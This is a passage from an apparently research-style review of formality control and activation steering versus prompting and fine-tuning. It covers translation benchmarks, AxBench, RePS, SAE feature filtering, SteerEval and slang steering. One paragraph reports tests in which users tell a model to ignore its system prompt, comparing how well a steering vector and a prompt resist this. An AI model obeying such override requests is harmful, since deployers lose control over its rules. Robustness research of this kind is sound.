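A small translation model with a tag controlled formality as well as a far larger model given 16 examples, but its translations were worse by the estimated quality scores. BLEU scores don't show this difference, perhaps because fine-tuning and examples both teach a system to phrase things as the CoCoA-MT translators did.

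Two examples raised Claude's accuracy by 12 points over an instruction alone. An instruction names a register, while examples also show which words the benchmark counts, so some of the gain may come from better compliance and some from a better match with the marked phrases. Dividing strict by matched accuracy gives roughly the share of translations the program could score. This share rose only from about 67% with an instruction alone to 71% with 16 examples, so most of the improvement came from fewer translations in the wrong register.

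Preference training can also trade translation quality for control over register. The model learns to make the translation in the requested register more probable than the one in the other register. Both translations are equally good, so the comparison doesn't reward quality, and NLLB gained 2.6 points of accuracy while BLEU and estimated quality fell. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues then used Claude to generate preferred translations that were also better than the rejected ones. Accuracy stayed at 97.9% and estimated quality rose to 71.2.

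CoCoA-MT tests mainly pronouns and verb endings, and always starts from English, so scores near 100% on it don't mean that formality is a solved problem. According to *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024), existing formality datasets were either large but limited to English or German, or multilingual but small. FAME-MT provides 11.2 million automatically labelled translations between European languages. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues had a language model rewrite part of it in the opposite register, and professional translators checked the test examples. The formality markers in the new set are much more varied and are often word choices, as when "can be attributed to" becomes "come from".

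On this set, the tag-trained NLLB scored 84% and Qwen3 with LoRA 86%, both more than 10 points below their CoCoA-MT results. The two sets also use different language pairs, so varied vocabulary may not explain the whole drop. A steering method that controls *du* and *Sie* may not work as well on this broader kind of formality.

### Labels against descriptions of the situation

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, from June 2026, updates the comparison with Gemma-3-27B on CoCoA-MT. Its simplest condition adds a line to the prompt asking for a formal or informal register. The paper calls this a categorical tag, but Gemma had no special training on it, so it is a short instruction in this report's terms. Another condition names the register along with the audience and subject. The most interesting condition describes only the situation, without mentioning register, so the model has to work out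 how formal to be.

The short instruction reached 95.0% matched accuracy over eight languages, close to what Jauregi Unanue and colleagues got from fine-tuning. The description of the situation reached 93.1%. A model unaffected by the request would score 50%, so the instruction added 45 points and the description added 43.1, or 96% as much. The longer brief that named the register did worse than both, averaging 88.4%, with Hindi at 71% and French and Japanese at 79%, so adding detail to a simple request can evidently reduce accuracy.

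The 93.1% comes from a second attempt. For one third of the material, the original formal scenario was a public forum where two people had just met. With the explicit instruction, 100% of the scorable German translations of this material were formal, but with the forum scenario only 7.4% were. Formal accuracy with the forum scenario was about 2% in Spanish and Italian, 72% in Japanese and 90% in Hindi. When the researchers replaced the forum with a professional conference, formal accuracy on this material rose to between 77.5% and 100%. The original scenario was a poor test because the model was following each language's conventions for forums, although changing a prompt after seeing the results normally makes a method look better than it is.

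A steering vector for formality has the same limitation as a single label, because adding it pushes every language in the same direction. Someone still has to choose the direction and strength for each language.

Gemma adjusts its formality to the situation even without being asked. Its German was formal in 78% of the scorable customer-support sentences but only 11% of the chats. In French the figures were 95% and 66%. Defaulting to formal language can be a problem in casual text. In languages where the model was more often formal in chats, its uninstructed social-media translations suited their purpose less well (a rank correlation of −0.96 across seven languages). There was no such relationship for news, where formality is appropriate.

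Here too, matched accuracy covers only the translations the program could score, which were 81% of the Dutch, 72% of the German and only 39% of the Japanese. The situation prompt's 85% accuracy in Japanese therefore leaves out most of the Japanese output.

The same researchers also tested few-shot prompting on other texts, with an LLM judge rating from 0 to 100 how well each translation suited its purpose. Gemma-3-12B averaged 74.2 with a fixed prompt, 77.1 with five examples and 85.4 with an instruction. Examples helped Claude a lot, probably because they showed the register it had to produce, whereas here the program chose examples with a similar meaning, whatever their register.

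### Transfer to new languages

Few languages have labelled examples, and the number of translation directions grows quickly with the number of languages. English and the eight other languages now in CoCoA-MT make 72 directions, but the dataset covers only eight of them. Controlling formality would take much less labelling if a tag, vector or adapter trained on some languages also worked in the rest.

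Researchers have often responded to a lack of training data by making more. Rippeth, Agrawal and Carpuat used rules and classifiers to label ordinary translations for Russian and Italian, which had no training pairs in the 2022 shared task. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues matched CoCoA-MT translations of the same English sentence to create training pairs for 56 directions without English, such as Hindi to German. Preference training improved accuracy in these directions too, which shows that the method works in many languages. But they trained a separate model for each direction, so the result doesn't show that one trained model transfers to others.

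*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* offers more direct evidence. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, often broke down when its prompt described the audience and tone. With the description, 45.5% of its Javanese translations were missing or in the wrong language, compared with 7% without it. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on Ukrainian translations by the 27B model and used it for Javanese. Failures fell to 7.6%, close to the 4.0% with an adapter trained on Javanese. The judge's rating of how well the translations suited their purpose rose from 29 to 45, compared with 50 for the Javanese adapter.

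The adapter had learned to follow a description while still doing the task, and that skill did not depend on the language. It is less clear whether any knowledge of register transferred. Javanese has elaborate speech levels that Ukrainian lacks, and much of the higher rating must come simply from the translations now being in Javanese.

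## Large benchmarks of steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The large benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 add vectors to finished chat models, whereas the translation researchers trained their vectors together with at least part of the translator. The benchmarks compare these vectors with prompts and fine-tuning on dozens or hundreds of targets. Most of the targets are topics, so the results only partly apply to register. But the benchmarks test every method on the same kind of target and score it with the same judge, which the translation experiments rarely did.

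### AxBench

The task in AxBench is to work a given concept into answers to ordinary user instructions. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions language models have written for sparse autoencoder features. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of these descriptions at each of two layers in two open chat models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The trained methods used 144 examples per concept. For the steering methods, the strength was chosen from 14 values. GPT-4o-mini gave each output three ratings, and the table shows the average of their harmonic means, on a scale from 0 to 2.

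| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
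| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Each layer has its own list of concepts, so even the prompt's scores differ between layers. Full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts per list, on the smaller model.

LoReFT, or low-rank representation fine-tuning, came second. It edits the activations of the prompt's tokens in a few layers:

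h′ = h + (hW₁ + b − hW₂)W₂ᵀ

Here hW₂ gives the activation's components along a few directions, hW₁ + b gives the target values for those components, and W₂ᵀ converts the difference into a change to the activation. LoReFT has the best result in AxBench among the methods that Wu and colleagues group as fine-tuning, but it edits activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The averages also give a minimum for how often each method failed outright. Since the ratings are whole numbers, their harmonic mean is 0 if any rating is 0 and at least 1 otherwise. Difference in means averaged 0.239, so it scored above zero on at most 23.9% of its responses. It therefore failed on at least three responses in four, by missing the concept, ignoring the instruction or producing garbled text. The SAE features failed on at least 83% of responses, and the prompt failed on at least about 11%.

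Prompting gained most from the larger model, with its score rising from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model. ReFT-r1 was competitive with prompting only on the 2B model, and its average score fell from 0.57 there to 0.52 on the 9B model.

One concept, "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", is close to a tone. Wu and colleagues reproduce several of Gemma-2-9B's attempts to explain natural selection while expressing this concept. When prompted, the model compared evolution to a sculptor and explained how birds' beaks adapt. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept and 2 on each of the other measures, or 1.5 overall. When the model was steered with the SAE feature, its answer began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described a well-attended event. This answer scored 1.2 overall.

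ReFT-r1 had a narrow range of usable strengths on the same question. At a strength of 0.2, the answer lacked the concept. At 1.0, it described a joyful meadow scene and said little about evolution, and at 1.2 it described only picnics and laughter. A user who wants a cheerful explanation wants only the tone to change, but in these samples the steering methods also changed the content.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

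AxBench also tests whether each method can detect a concept in existing text. Difference in means does this by taking the dot product of each activation with the steering vector and combining the results into one score per text. AxBench measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

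Difference in means scored highest here, at 0.942. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, scored 0.940 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.938, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Asking a language model whether the concept was present scored 0.929, and the SAE features scored 0.695.

The ranking of methods changes completely when the same directions are used to produce a concept rather than detect it. The linear probe scored 0.940 in detection but 0.098 in steering, near the bottom of the benchmark. Wu and colleagues also chose SAE features by how well they detected each concept in the training examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157.

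A direction can separate two sets of texts by a feature that merely accompanies the concept, such as topic in the earlier example of contracts and party invitations. Vocabulary alone can separate texts well, as in AxBench, where a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. So near-perfect separation of formal from casual emails is weak evidence that a direction will make a model write formally.

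### Advantages and handicaps in AxBench

Prompting did best even though nobody tuned the prompt, and the wording can matter a good deal. Yang and colleagues tested 50 text concepts on Gemma-2-2B. A fixed one-line instruction raised the concept rating by 0.77 points and lowered relevance by 0.30, while a prompt that a language model wrote for each concept raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11.

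However, the prompts suited the task unusually well. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write prompts, with examples if useful, to make the model mention the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context", and the judge rewarded such mentions. The trained methods had to learn the same behaviour from responses written by GPT-4o-mini, which was allowed to be less than fully coherent, so some of their training data may have been poor.

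Bad labels made steering with SAE features less effective but did not harm prompting. The 2B model had a second problem, because the available SAEs came from the base model and the benchmark steers the chat model. When Wu and colleagues clamped the features instead of adding them, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

Methods that learn a direction were also at a less obvious disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by how well each method detected concepts, which is a poor guide to how well it steers. The supervised steering vector scored 0.072 on the 2B model at layer 10. A later experiment used nearly the same training objective but searched for settings that improved steering, and it reached 0.663 on the same concepts, so the original settings may have lowered the score substantially.

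AxBench's choice of concepts matters most when applying its results to style. About a quarter of the concepts concern computer code and another 8% mathematics. The rest include "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Biographical information about a person". Prompting suits a topic like rental equipment because the user can just name it. Formality applies to a whole text and is harder to describe, so steering might compare better there, but AxBench's results can't show whether it does.

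### The dispute over SAE features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench steered with the wrong features. It distinguishes features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model write certain words. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, one feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". Turning it up had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" produced a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

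They measure this difference with an output score. First they list the words that a feature's decoder direction favours. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and look at the listed word the model now ranks highest. With r for the word's rank, p for its probability and V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p

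before and after the intervention, and the output score is the increase in P. If amplifying the "hair" feature makes "hair" the top prediction with a probability of 0.8, and the word was very unlikely before, the score is about 0.8. Most features have output scores near zero, especially in early layers.

Filtering by this score improved the AxBench results on Gemma-2-9B. The features that passed the strictest filter averaged 0.546 at layer 20, compared with 0.191 in the original benchmark, and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.140. They scored higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.401) and reached 87% of its score at layer 20 (0.630), but still had about half the prompt's score or less.

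The filter accounts for only part of the gain. When Arad and colleagues reran the test without it, the features scored 0.293 and 0.387, so three quarters of the improvement over AxBench at layer 31 came from the rerun. They suggest that they drew different instructions or that the judge is unstable. Both explanations are worrying because many of the rankings in AxBench depend on differences of 0.1 or 0.2.

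Filtering also drops the concepts whose features fail, so the filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, while the prompt's score of 1.075 covers all 500. In an earlier test across all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features, and the strictest AxBench filter uses a threshold ten times higher. This is fine for someone browsing for features that work, but someone who needs to control formality has nothing to steer with if the formality feature fails the filter.

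*From Input to Output* (2026) deals with this problem by plotting the steering score against the share of concepts kept. Its filter uses a language model to judge each feature from descriptions of what activates it and how it affects the output. On Gemma-2-2B, the area under the curve with this filter was 23.2% higher than with no filter and 30.5% higher than with the output score, so filtering by the output score did slightly worse than not filtering. The unfiltered score was only 0.140, so a 23% gain still leaves the features far behind prompting.

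*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with more of the top-ranked features at once did not consistently improve results under any of the ranking methods tested, because features with little or even negative effect began to outweigh the useful ones.

The output score has another problem for style. It picks out features that push a few particular words to the top of the model's predictions after a neutral opening. A feature for hair does that, but a feature for formality would probably shift the probabilities of hundreds of words slightly, so the filter might throw it out. Arad and colleagues did not test this.

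### Features matched to human labels

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels themselves. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, and treated each SAE feature as a detector for the tags that users had chosen. A feature "predicts" a tag when it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored each pairing of a feature and a tag by

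F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP counts the tagged posts the feature catches, FP the untagged posts it fires on and FN the tagged posts it misses. The weight w adjusts for how common the tag is. They set it as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, which makes false alarms expensive.

Suppose 50 of 5,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature fires on 40 of them and on 10 other posts. With w = 1, F1 would be 80/100, or 0.8. With the chosen setting, w is about 10, so the score drops to 80/(80 + 101 + 10), or 0.42. The features that survive rarely fire on posts without the tag. Jørgensen and Hansen then dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, kept the 50 best pairs and steered Gemma-2-9B towards the tags.

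On several forums the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result. The output score contributed little, which suggests that most of the improvement came from matching features to human labels. They tuned the procedure on seven of the forums at layer 32, and it also worked at layer 17, which they hadn't used for tuning. Unlike Arad and colleagues, they got results close to the original AxBench scores when they steered with 100 random Neuronpedia features, so their improvement doesn't come from their rerun being more lenient overall.

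Prompting still did better, and it also scored higher on these tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions. "Baseball" is easier for a model to write about and for a judge to spot than "Layout attributes in a UI design context". LoRA would presumably have improved on the easier concepts too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train it on them. They compared their scores with LoRA's score on the harder AxBench concepts, so "close to LoRA" overstates how well SAE features would do in a direct comparison.

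The easier concepts don't fully explain the improvement, because they should have raised the concept ratings of features and prompts by similar amounts. Instead, the gap between those ratings mostly closed. The features did produce the concepts described by their new labels, so the remaining gap in the overall score must come largely from relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than in products.

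AxBench also derived its concepts from SAE features, so both tests favour SAEs to some extent because they cover only concepts an SAE might contain. The test by Jørgensen and Hansen favours them more, because it keeps the best 50 matches out of a huge number of possible pairs. A fair test for register would fix the target first, for example with the informal sentences and formal rewrites that Niu and colleagues used, and then look for the best feature. The matching procedure would work with such data, but Stack Exchange users don't tag their posts as formal or casual.

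### Vectors trained on preferences

The other reply to AxBench, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), came from a team that overlaps with AxBench's. The team suspected that the training objective was at fault. ReFT-r1 and the supervised steering vector learn to imitate example responses, whereas developers train chat models partly on preferences between two responses. The team's method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), therefore pairs an ordinary response y to each instruction x with a response yᶜ that contains the concept.

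With the steering vector added, the response with the concept should win. RePS computes its lead as

Δ⁺ = (β/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

where |y| is the length of a response and p is the steered model's probability. The factor β is larger when the unsteered model finds the response with the concept improbable, so unusual behaviour gets a stronger push. Training also computes a second lead, Δ⁻, in which the ordinary response should win. For that one, the program removes the concept's direction w from the activation instead of adding it:

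h′ = h − (max(h·w, 0) / ‖w‖²) w

With the toy vector used earlier, w = (2, 0, −1) and h = (1, 1, 1), the dot product is 1 and the squared length is 5. The new activation is (1, 1, 1) − 0.2 × (2, 0, −1) = (0.6, 1, 1.2), whose dot product with w is zero. Training adjusts w to increase both leads. It also varies the steering strength at random so that the vector works at many strengths, which is useful if a user wants to set a degree of formality.

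The method is called "reference-free" in contrast to BiPO, an earlier preference method that keeps the steered model close to the original. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that staying close to the original limits steering, because steered text is often text that the original model would hardly ever write. BiPO vectors scored only about 0.2 on the Gemma-2 models. The argument is strongest for unusual behavior, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming. Formal answers are not unusual for a chat model, so staying close to the original may do less harm when the target is register.

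The next table gives steering scores for models up to 27 billion parameters. "Imitation" means training on example responses, as in AxBench, but with the random strengths and a more thorough search for good settings.

| Model and layer | Prompt | Vector, imitation | Vector, RePS | LoRA, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.793 |
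| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.950 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.982 |

A RePS vector scored higher than the prompt on the smallest model at layer 10 and lower everywhere else, reaching 82% of the prompt's score on the 27B model. The scores of the two Gemma-3 models can't be compared with those above them, because their test used a different set of 100 concepts and allowed responses of up to 768 tokens instead of 128. The vector and the prompt can still be compared within each row, and those comparisons don't show the vector catching up as models grow. The largest model here is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models follow instructions better, so prompting has probably improved since.

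On the Gemma-3 models, a single steering vector scored about 30% higher than LoRA trained with the same objective, whereas LoRA had scored higher in AxBench. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a longer search for settings might have helped LoRA. RePS scored only slightly higher than imitation on these models (1.269 against 1.228 at 27B), so much of the progress since AxBench seems to come from better tuning.

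They also used the vectors in reverse, to keep a concept out of the text. A system prompt again worked better in ordinary use, scoring 1.258 against the vector's 1.031 on the 27B model. The vector worked better when the user told the model to ignore its system prompt, scoring 0.734 against the prompt's 0.275 on 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts. Placing the system prompt after the user's message lowered its score further, to 0.135. A company that wants its chatbot to stay formal whatever customers type might therefore have reason to prefer a vector, though the rules in this test were not about register.

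### Methods that beat the prompt

By 2026, some steering methods scored higher than prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained interventions to imitate the effect of a prompt, and report in *Steer Like the LLM* that these compare favourably with prompting on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues confirmed this in their comparison of 23 methods. Part of that comparison, on 50 text concepts with Gemma-2-2B, shows where the higher scores come from. Changes are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2.

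| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Prompt imitation, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Prompt imitation expressed the concept 0.35 points more strongly than the prompt did, but lost 0.37 points more relevance. This exchange can raise the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest rating. If the concept rating rises from 0 to 1 while the other two ratings are 2, the score rises from 0 to 1.5. If relevance then falls from 2 to 1, the score falls only to 1.2. A method can therefore win by forcing the concept into every answer, even if this makes the answers somewhat worse.

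Some loss of relevance may be acceptable if the aim is to mention a topic. In style control the content is supposed to stay the same, so losing relevance counts as a failure of the method, and a harmonic mean that penalizes this loss only modestly will overrate strong steering. Difference in means did poorly under any weighting, because it added less than a third as much of the concept as the prompt did and lost more relevance and fluency.

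### Broad style and exact wording

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, whose targets are much closer to style. It covers language features, sentiment and personality, each at three levels of detail. The first level sets a broad target, such as making the text more redundant. The second adds a way of doing it, such as restating each point in other words. The third requires exact wording, here the characters "(i.e.,". Each domain has eight targets at each level, for a total of 72.

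Each target has 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing. Each question has one answer that shows the property and one that doesn't, with as few other differences as possible. Human annotators checked the pairs. These pairs are better for computing a difference-in-means vector than AxBench's examples, in which the two sets answer different questions. The test questions also suit their targets, so a model doesn't have to mention rental equipment in an answer about evolution.

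GPT-4.1-mini rated concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and the scores are again harmonic means. The table shows the language-feature results for three open models, with the average over all domains and levels in the last column. The averages for Qwen and Llama are calculated from the scores Xu and colleagues list for each domain and level.

| Model | Method | Broad | Manner | Exact wording | All domains and levels |
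|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction only | 2.72 | 3.03 | 3.21 | 3.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 examples | 2.60 | 3.14 | 3.19 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference in means | 2.98 | 2.78 | 0.14 | 1.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RePS | 2.82 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 2.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Instruction only | 2.54 | 2.78 | 3.35 | 2.90 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 examples | 2.82 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.24 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Difference in means | 2.76 | 2.54 | 0.33 | 1.84 |
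| Qwen-2.5-7B | RePS | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.22 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction only | 2.74 | 3.14 | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 examples | 3.20 | 3.53 | 3.15 | 3.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference in means | 2.83 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 1.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RePS | 2.85 | 2.33 | 1.37 | 2.22 |

For broad language features, difference in means beat the plain instruction on all three models. On Gemma it scored 2.98 against 2.72, and the concept rating alone was 3.12 against 2.53. Gemma evidently did not write redundantly enough when prompted to, and the vector pushed it further. A prompt with three examples beat difference in means on Qwen and, by a wide margin, on Llama, but not on Gemma. Each of these scores averages only eight targets, so small differences such as 2.83 against 2.74 don't mean much.

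Difference in means did not work for exact wording. It scored 0.14 on Gemma, no better than the unsteered model's 0.15, while the instruction scored 3.21. Averaging may be one reason. If a marker takes up three tokens in a 100-token answer, and the vector averages over all the tokens, the marker supplies only about 3% of the average. Even a clean vector for "(i.e.,", added at every token, couldn't specify where the marker belongs. RePS, which trains on the probability of whole answers that contain the wording, did better at 2.00 but was still far below the prompt.

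This one level accounts for most of steering's deficit in the overall averages. Over the first two levels and all three domains, difference in means scored about 2.9 against 3.1 for the plain instruction on Gemma, 2.7 against 2.8 on Qwen, and 2.8 against 3.0 on Llama. In personality, RePS won at the second level on Gemma, with 3.48 against 3.27 for prompting with three examples. Difference in means did very poorly in AxBench, but it comes close to an instruction when the targets are broad and the training pairs are clean. Xu and colleagues think prompting dominated AxBench partly because the benchmark's concepts are narrow. That is plausible, but SteerEval also changed the examples, the questions and the models' task, so it doesn't isolate the cause.

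Xu and colleagues tested prompts with up to 16 examples. For broad targets and manners, the first few examples often produced most of the improvement. For exact wordings, additional examples helped less and sometimes lowered the score.

A request for a warmer or more formal tone resembles SteerEval's broad targets, so a steering vector has a reasonable chance of working as well as an instruction there. A house style that requires "Kind regards" at the end of every email depends on exact wording, so it belongs in the prompt. German formality falls between the two. *Sie* and *du* are particular words, but they recur throughout a text and appear alongside other signs of formality, so they should show up much more strongly in averaged activations than a rare marker does. SteerEval doesn't test this, because it covers only English and its language features are habits such as redundancy.

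## Experiments on formality, slang and translators' style

In the large benchmarks, steering came closest to prompting on broad targets, as Xu and colleagues found, but their targets did not include formality or slang. Smaller studies have tested style directly, and nearly all of them show that steering changes it. Far fewer show that steering works better than a prompt or fine-tuning, because many compared it with a weak alternative or none.

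### Style Vectors

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, steered Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, towards sentiments, emotions and Shakespearean English. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each style, using all the other styles in the dataset as the contrast. They also trained vectors to make the model reproduce individual sentences, but these had a weaker effect. Training them took 100 to 150 hours per dataset, while recording activations took at most eight.

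The test had 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and 49 open ones, such as what German bread rolls taste like. Steering barely changed the factual answers. It shifted the sentiment and emotion of the open answers in the intended direction, according to automatic classifiers.

The prompting baseline added one sentence, "Write the answer in a [...] manner", with the name of the style filled in. It had almost no effect on sentiment but a much larger effect on emotions. This is a weak test of prompting, because Konen and colleagues tried only one wording, on an early 7-billion-parameter model, but varied the strength of the vectors. They did not test few-shot prompting or fine-tuning.

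Shakespearean English is the target closest to register, but the paper illustrates its effect on the output only with sample answers, without scores or prompted answers for comparison. When steered towards it, Alpaca defined happiness as a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow", and went on to commend the soul to the Lord. The vector apparently added religious content as well as old-fashioned wording. The sentiment vectors had a similar problem because they came from restaurant reviews. When asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the positively steered model described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner.

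### Formality on Mistral 7B

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compared steering with a stronger prompt. They used Mistral 7B, an open chat model, and pairs of formal and informal sentences. To make a vector, they prompted the model with four worked examples and a new query, once with formal answers in the examples and once with informal ones. They averaged the activations for each style over 30 such prompts and subtracted one average from the other. They made a separate vector this way for each word position in the output.

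The steered model received only the query. The baseline was the unsteered model with an instruction and four examples in its prompt. The comparison did not include a fine-tuned model or an instruction without examples.

A classifier rated how formal each output was. For fluency, Scalena and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. They took the text that the few-shot prompt had produced and calculated

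ΔPPL = (its perplexity for the steered model without examples) − (its perplexity for the unsteered model with examples)

Steering towards formal text made little difference, because Mistral already wrote formally by default and the classifier's score reached its ceiling immediately. The informal score rose steadily with steering strength. In both directions, even mild steering produced a high ΔPPL. Switching the output to Italian, by contrast, took a strength of only 1 and produced a ΔPPL near zero.

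Scalena and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from steering text that already has the desired property, since a constant vector pushes formal sentences as hard as casual ones. Steering toward informality can cause the same problem after a few words, because once a reply has opened with "yeah, totally", the model tends to stay casual without further steering.

Their remedy is to set the strength again at every token:

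α = min(KL(p‖p′), 2)

p is the unsteered model's distribution over the likeliest next tokens, p′ is the distribution under strong steering, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. If steering would hardly change the next token, α falls to nearly zero. When they steered for language and unsafe content together, the strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens.

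The fluency measure, ΔPPL, may also exaggerate the damage for formality. It uses the few-shot output as the standard, and the model produced that output under an instruction to rewrite a sentence in another style. The steered model received the sentence as a question, with no request to rewrite it. The subtraction had probably removed most of the information about the task, since both sets of examples shared it. A model that answers "Are you posing a rhetorical question?" will assign a low probability to a rewrite of that question, even if its own answer is fluent.

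Steering had a clearer advantage when the output had to be informal and in another language. Given examples with both properties, Mistral switched language but mostly failed to write informally. Adding a vector for each property produced both with little loss of fluency, although a better-written prompt might have done as well.

Steering only the first token mostly failed in these experiments. In the Italian test, the model began with *Due* ("two") but continued in English, producing "Due to the arid climate". However, in *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) found across four models and five tasks that steering for a short span from the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of constant steering and did less harm to the model's other abilities. Together, these results suggest that steering every token is often excessive, but that the right duration depends on the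 target.

### Slang and informal register

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for SAE features of informal language in Gemma-2-9B using words with both literal and slang meanings, such as "fire", which can mean flames or something excellent. They collected 8,621 uses of such words in English, Hebrew and Russian, each labelled as literal or slang. Because the same words appear in both groups, a feature that responds only to the word can't separate them. This is a much better contrast than comparing contracts with party invitations, although the literal and slang uses still differ in meaning and often in mood.

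They scored each feature by

Δ = (share of slang tokens on which it is active) − (share of literal tokens on which it is active)

One feature was active on 59.9% of the English slang tokens and 7.8% of the literal ones, a difference (Δ) of 52.1 percentage points. Kialy and colleagues ranked the features in each language and compared the three top-100 lists. At layer 20, ten features appeared on all three lists and 210 appeared on only one. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was seven, so the shared group is small but very unlikely to be a coincidence.

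To steer the model, they averaged the decoder directions of the ten shared features, scaled the result to length 1 and added it at every generated token, with strengths from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal). The model completed 20 openings such as "The coffee from that shop tastes" in nine languages. GPT-4o-mini then rated each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal).

Formality fell as the strength rose in every language, with correlations of −0.51 in English and Russian and −0.40 in Hebrew. The other six languages were not used to choose the features, but their results were similar: −0.51 in Japanese, −0.50 in Thai, −0.46 in German, −0.44 in Amharic, −0.43 in Hindi and −0.33 in Georgian. Average formality in these six fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal.

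That is a large shift on a scale from 0 to 1, but the control is imprecise. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with steering strength explains only 11% to 26% of the variation in formality. The rest comes from other sources, such as the different openings and the judge's errors. Most of the change was on the informal side, so the vector was better at making text casual than formal. With formal steering, "Yo, that party was" continued with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people", which has no slang but is hardly formal.

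In a control experiment, raising the steering strength from −150 to 150 lowered average formality in English from 0.62 to 0.17 with the shared features, but average formality stayed between 0.42 and 0.44 with randomly chosen ones. This shows that strong steering doesn't make text look informal regardless of the features used. Text starts to become incoherent at strengths above 100, so the main experiment gives a better idea of the usable effect.

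About 10% of the completions in the main experiment switched language, mostly to English. Roughly half of the ten features favour recognisable English slang such as "dudes" and "vibes", which may explain the switches. The formality ratings are less certain outside English and German. The judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.77 in English and 0.80 in German, but 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian, and nobody checked it in the other five languages.

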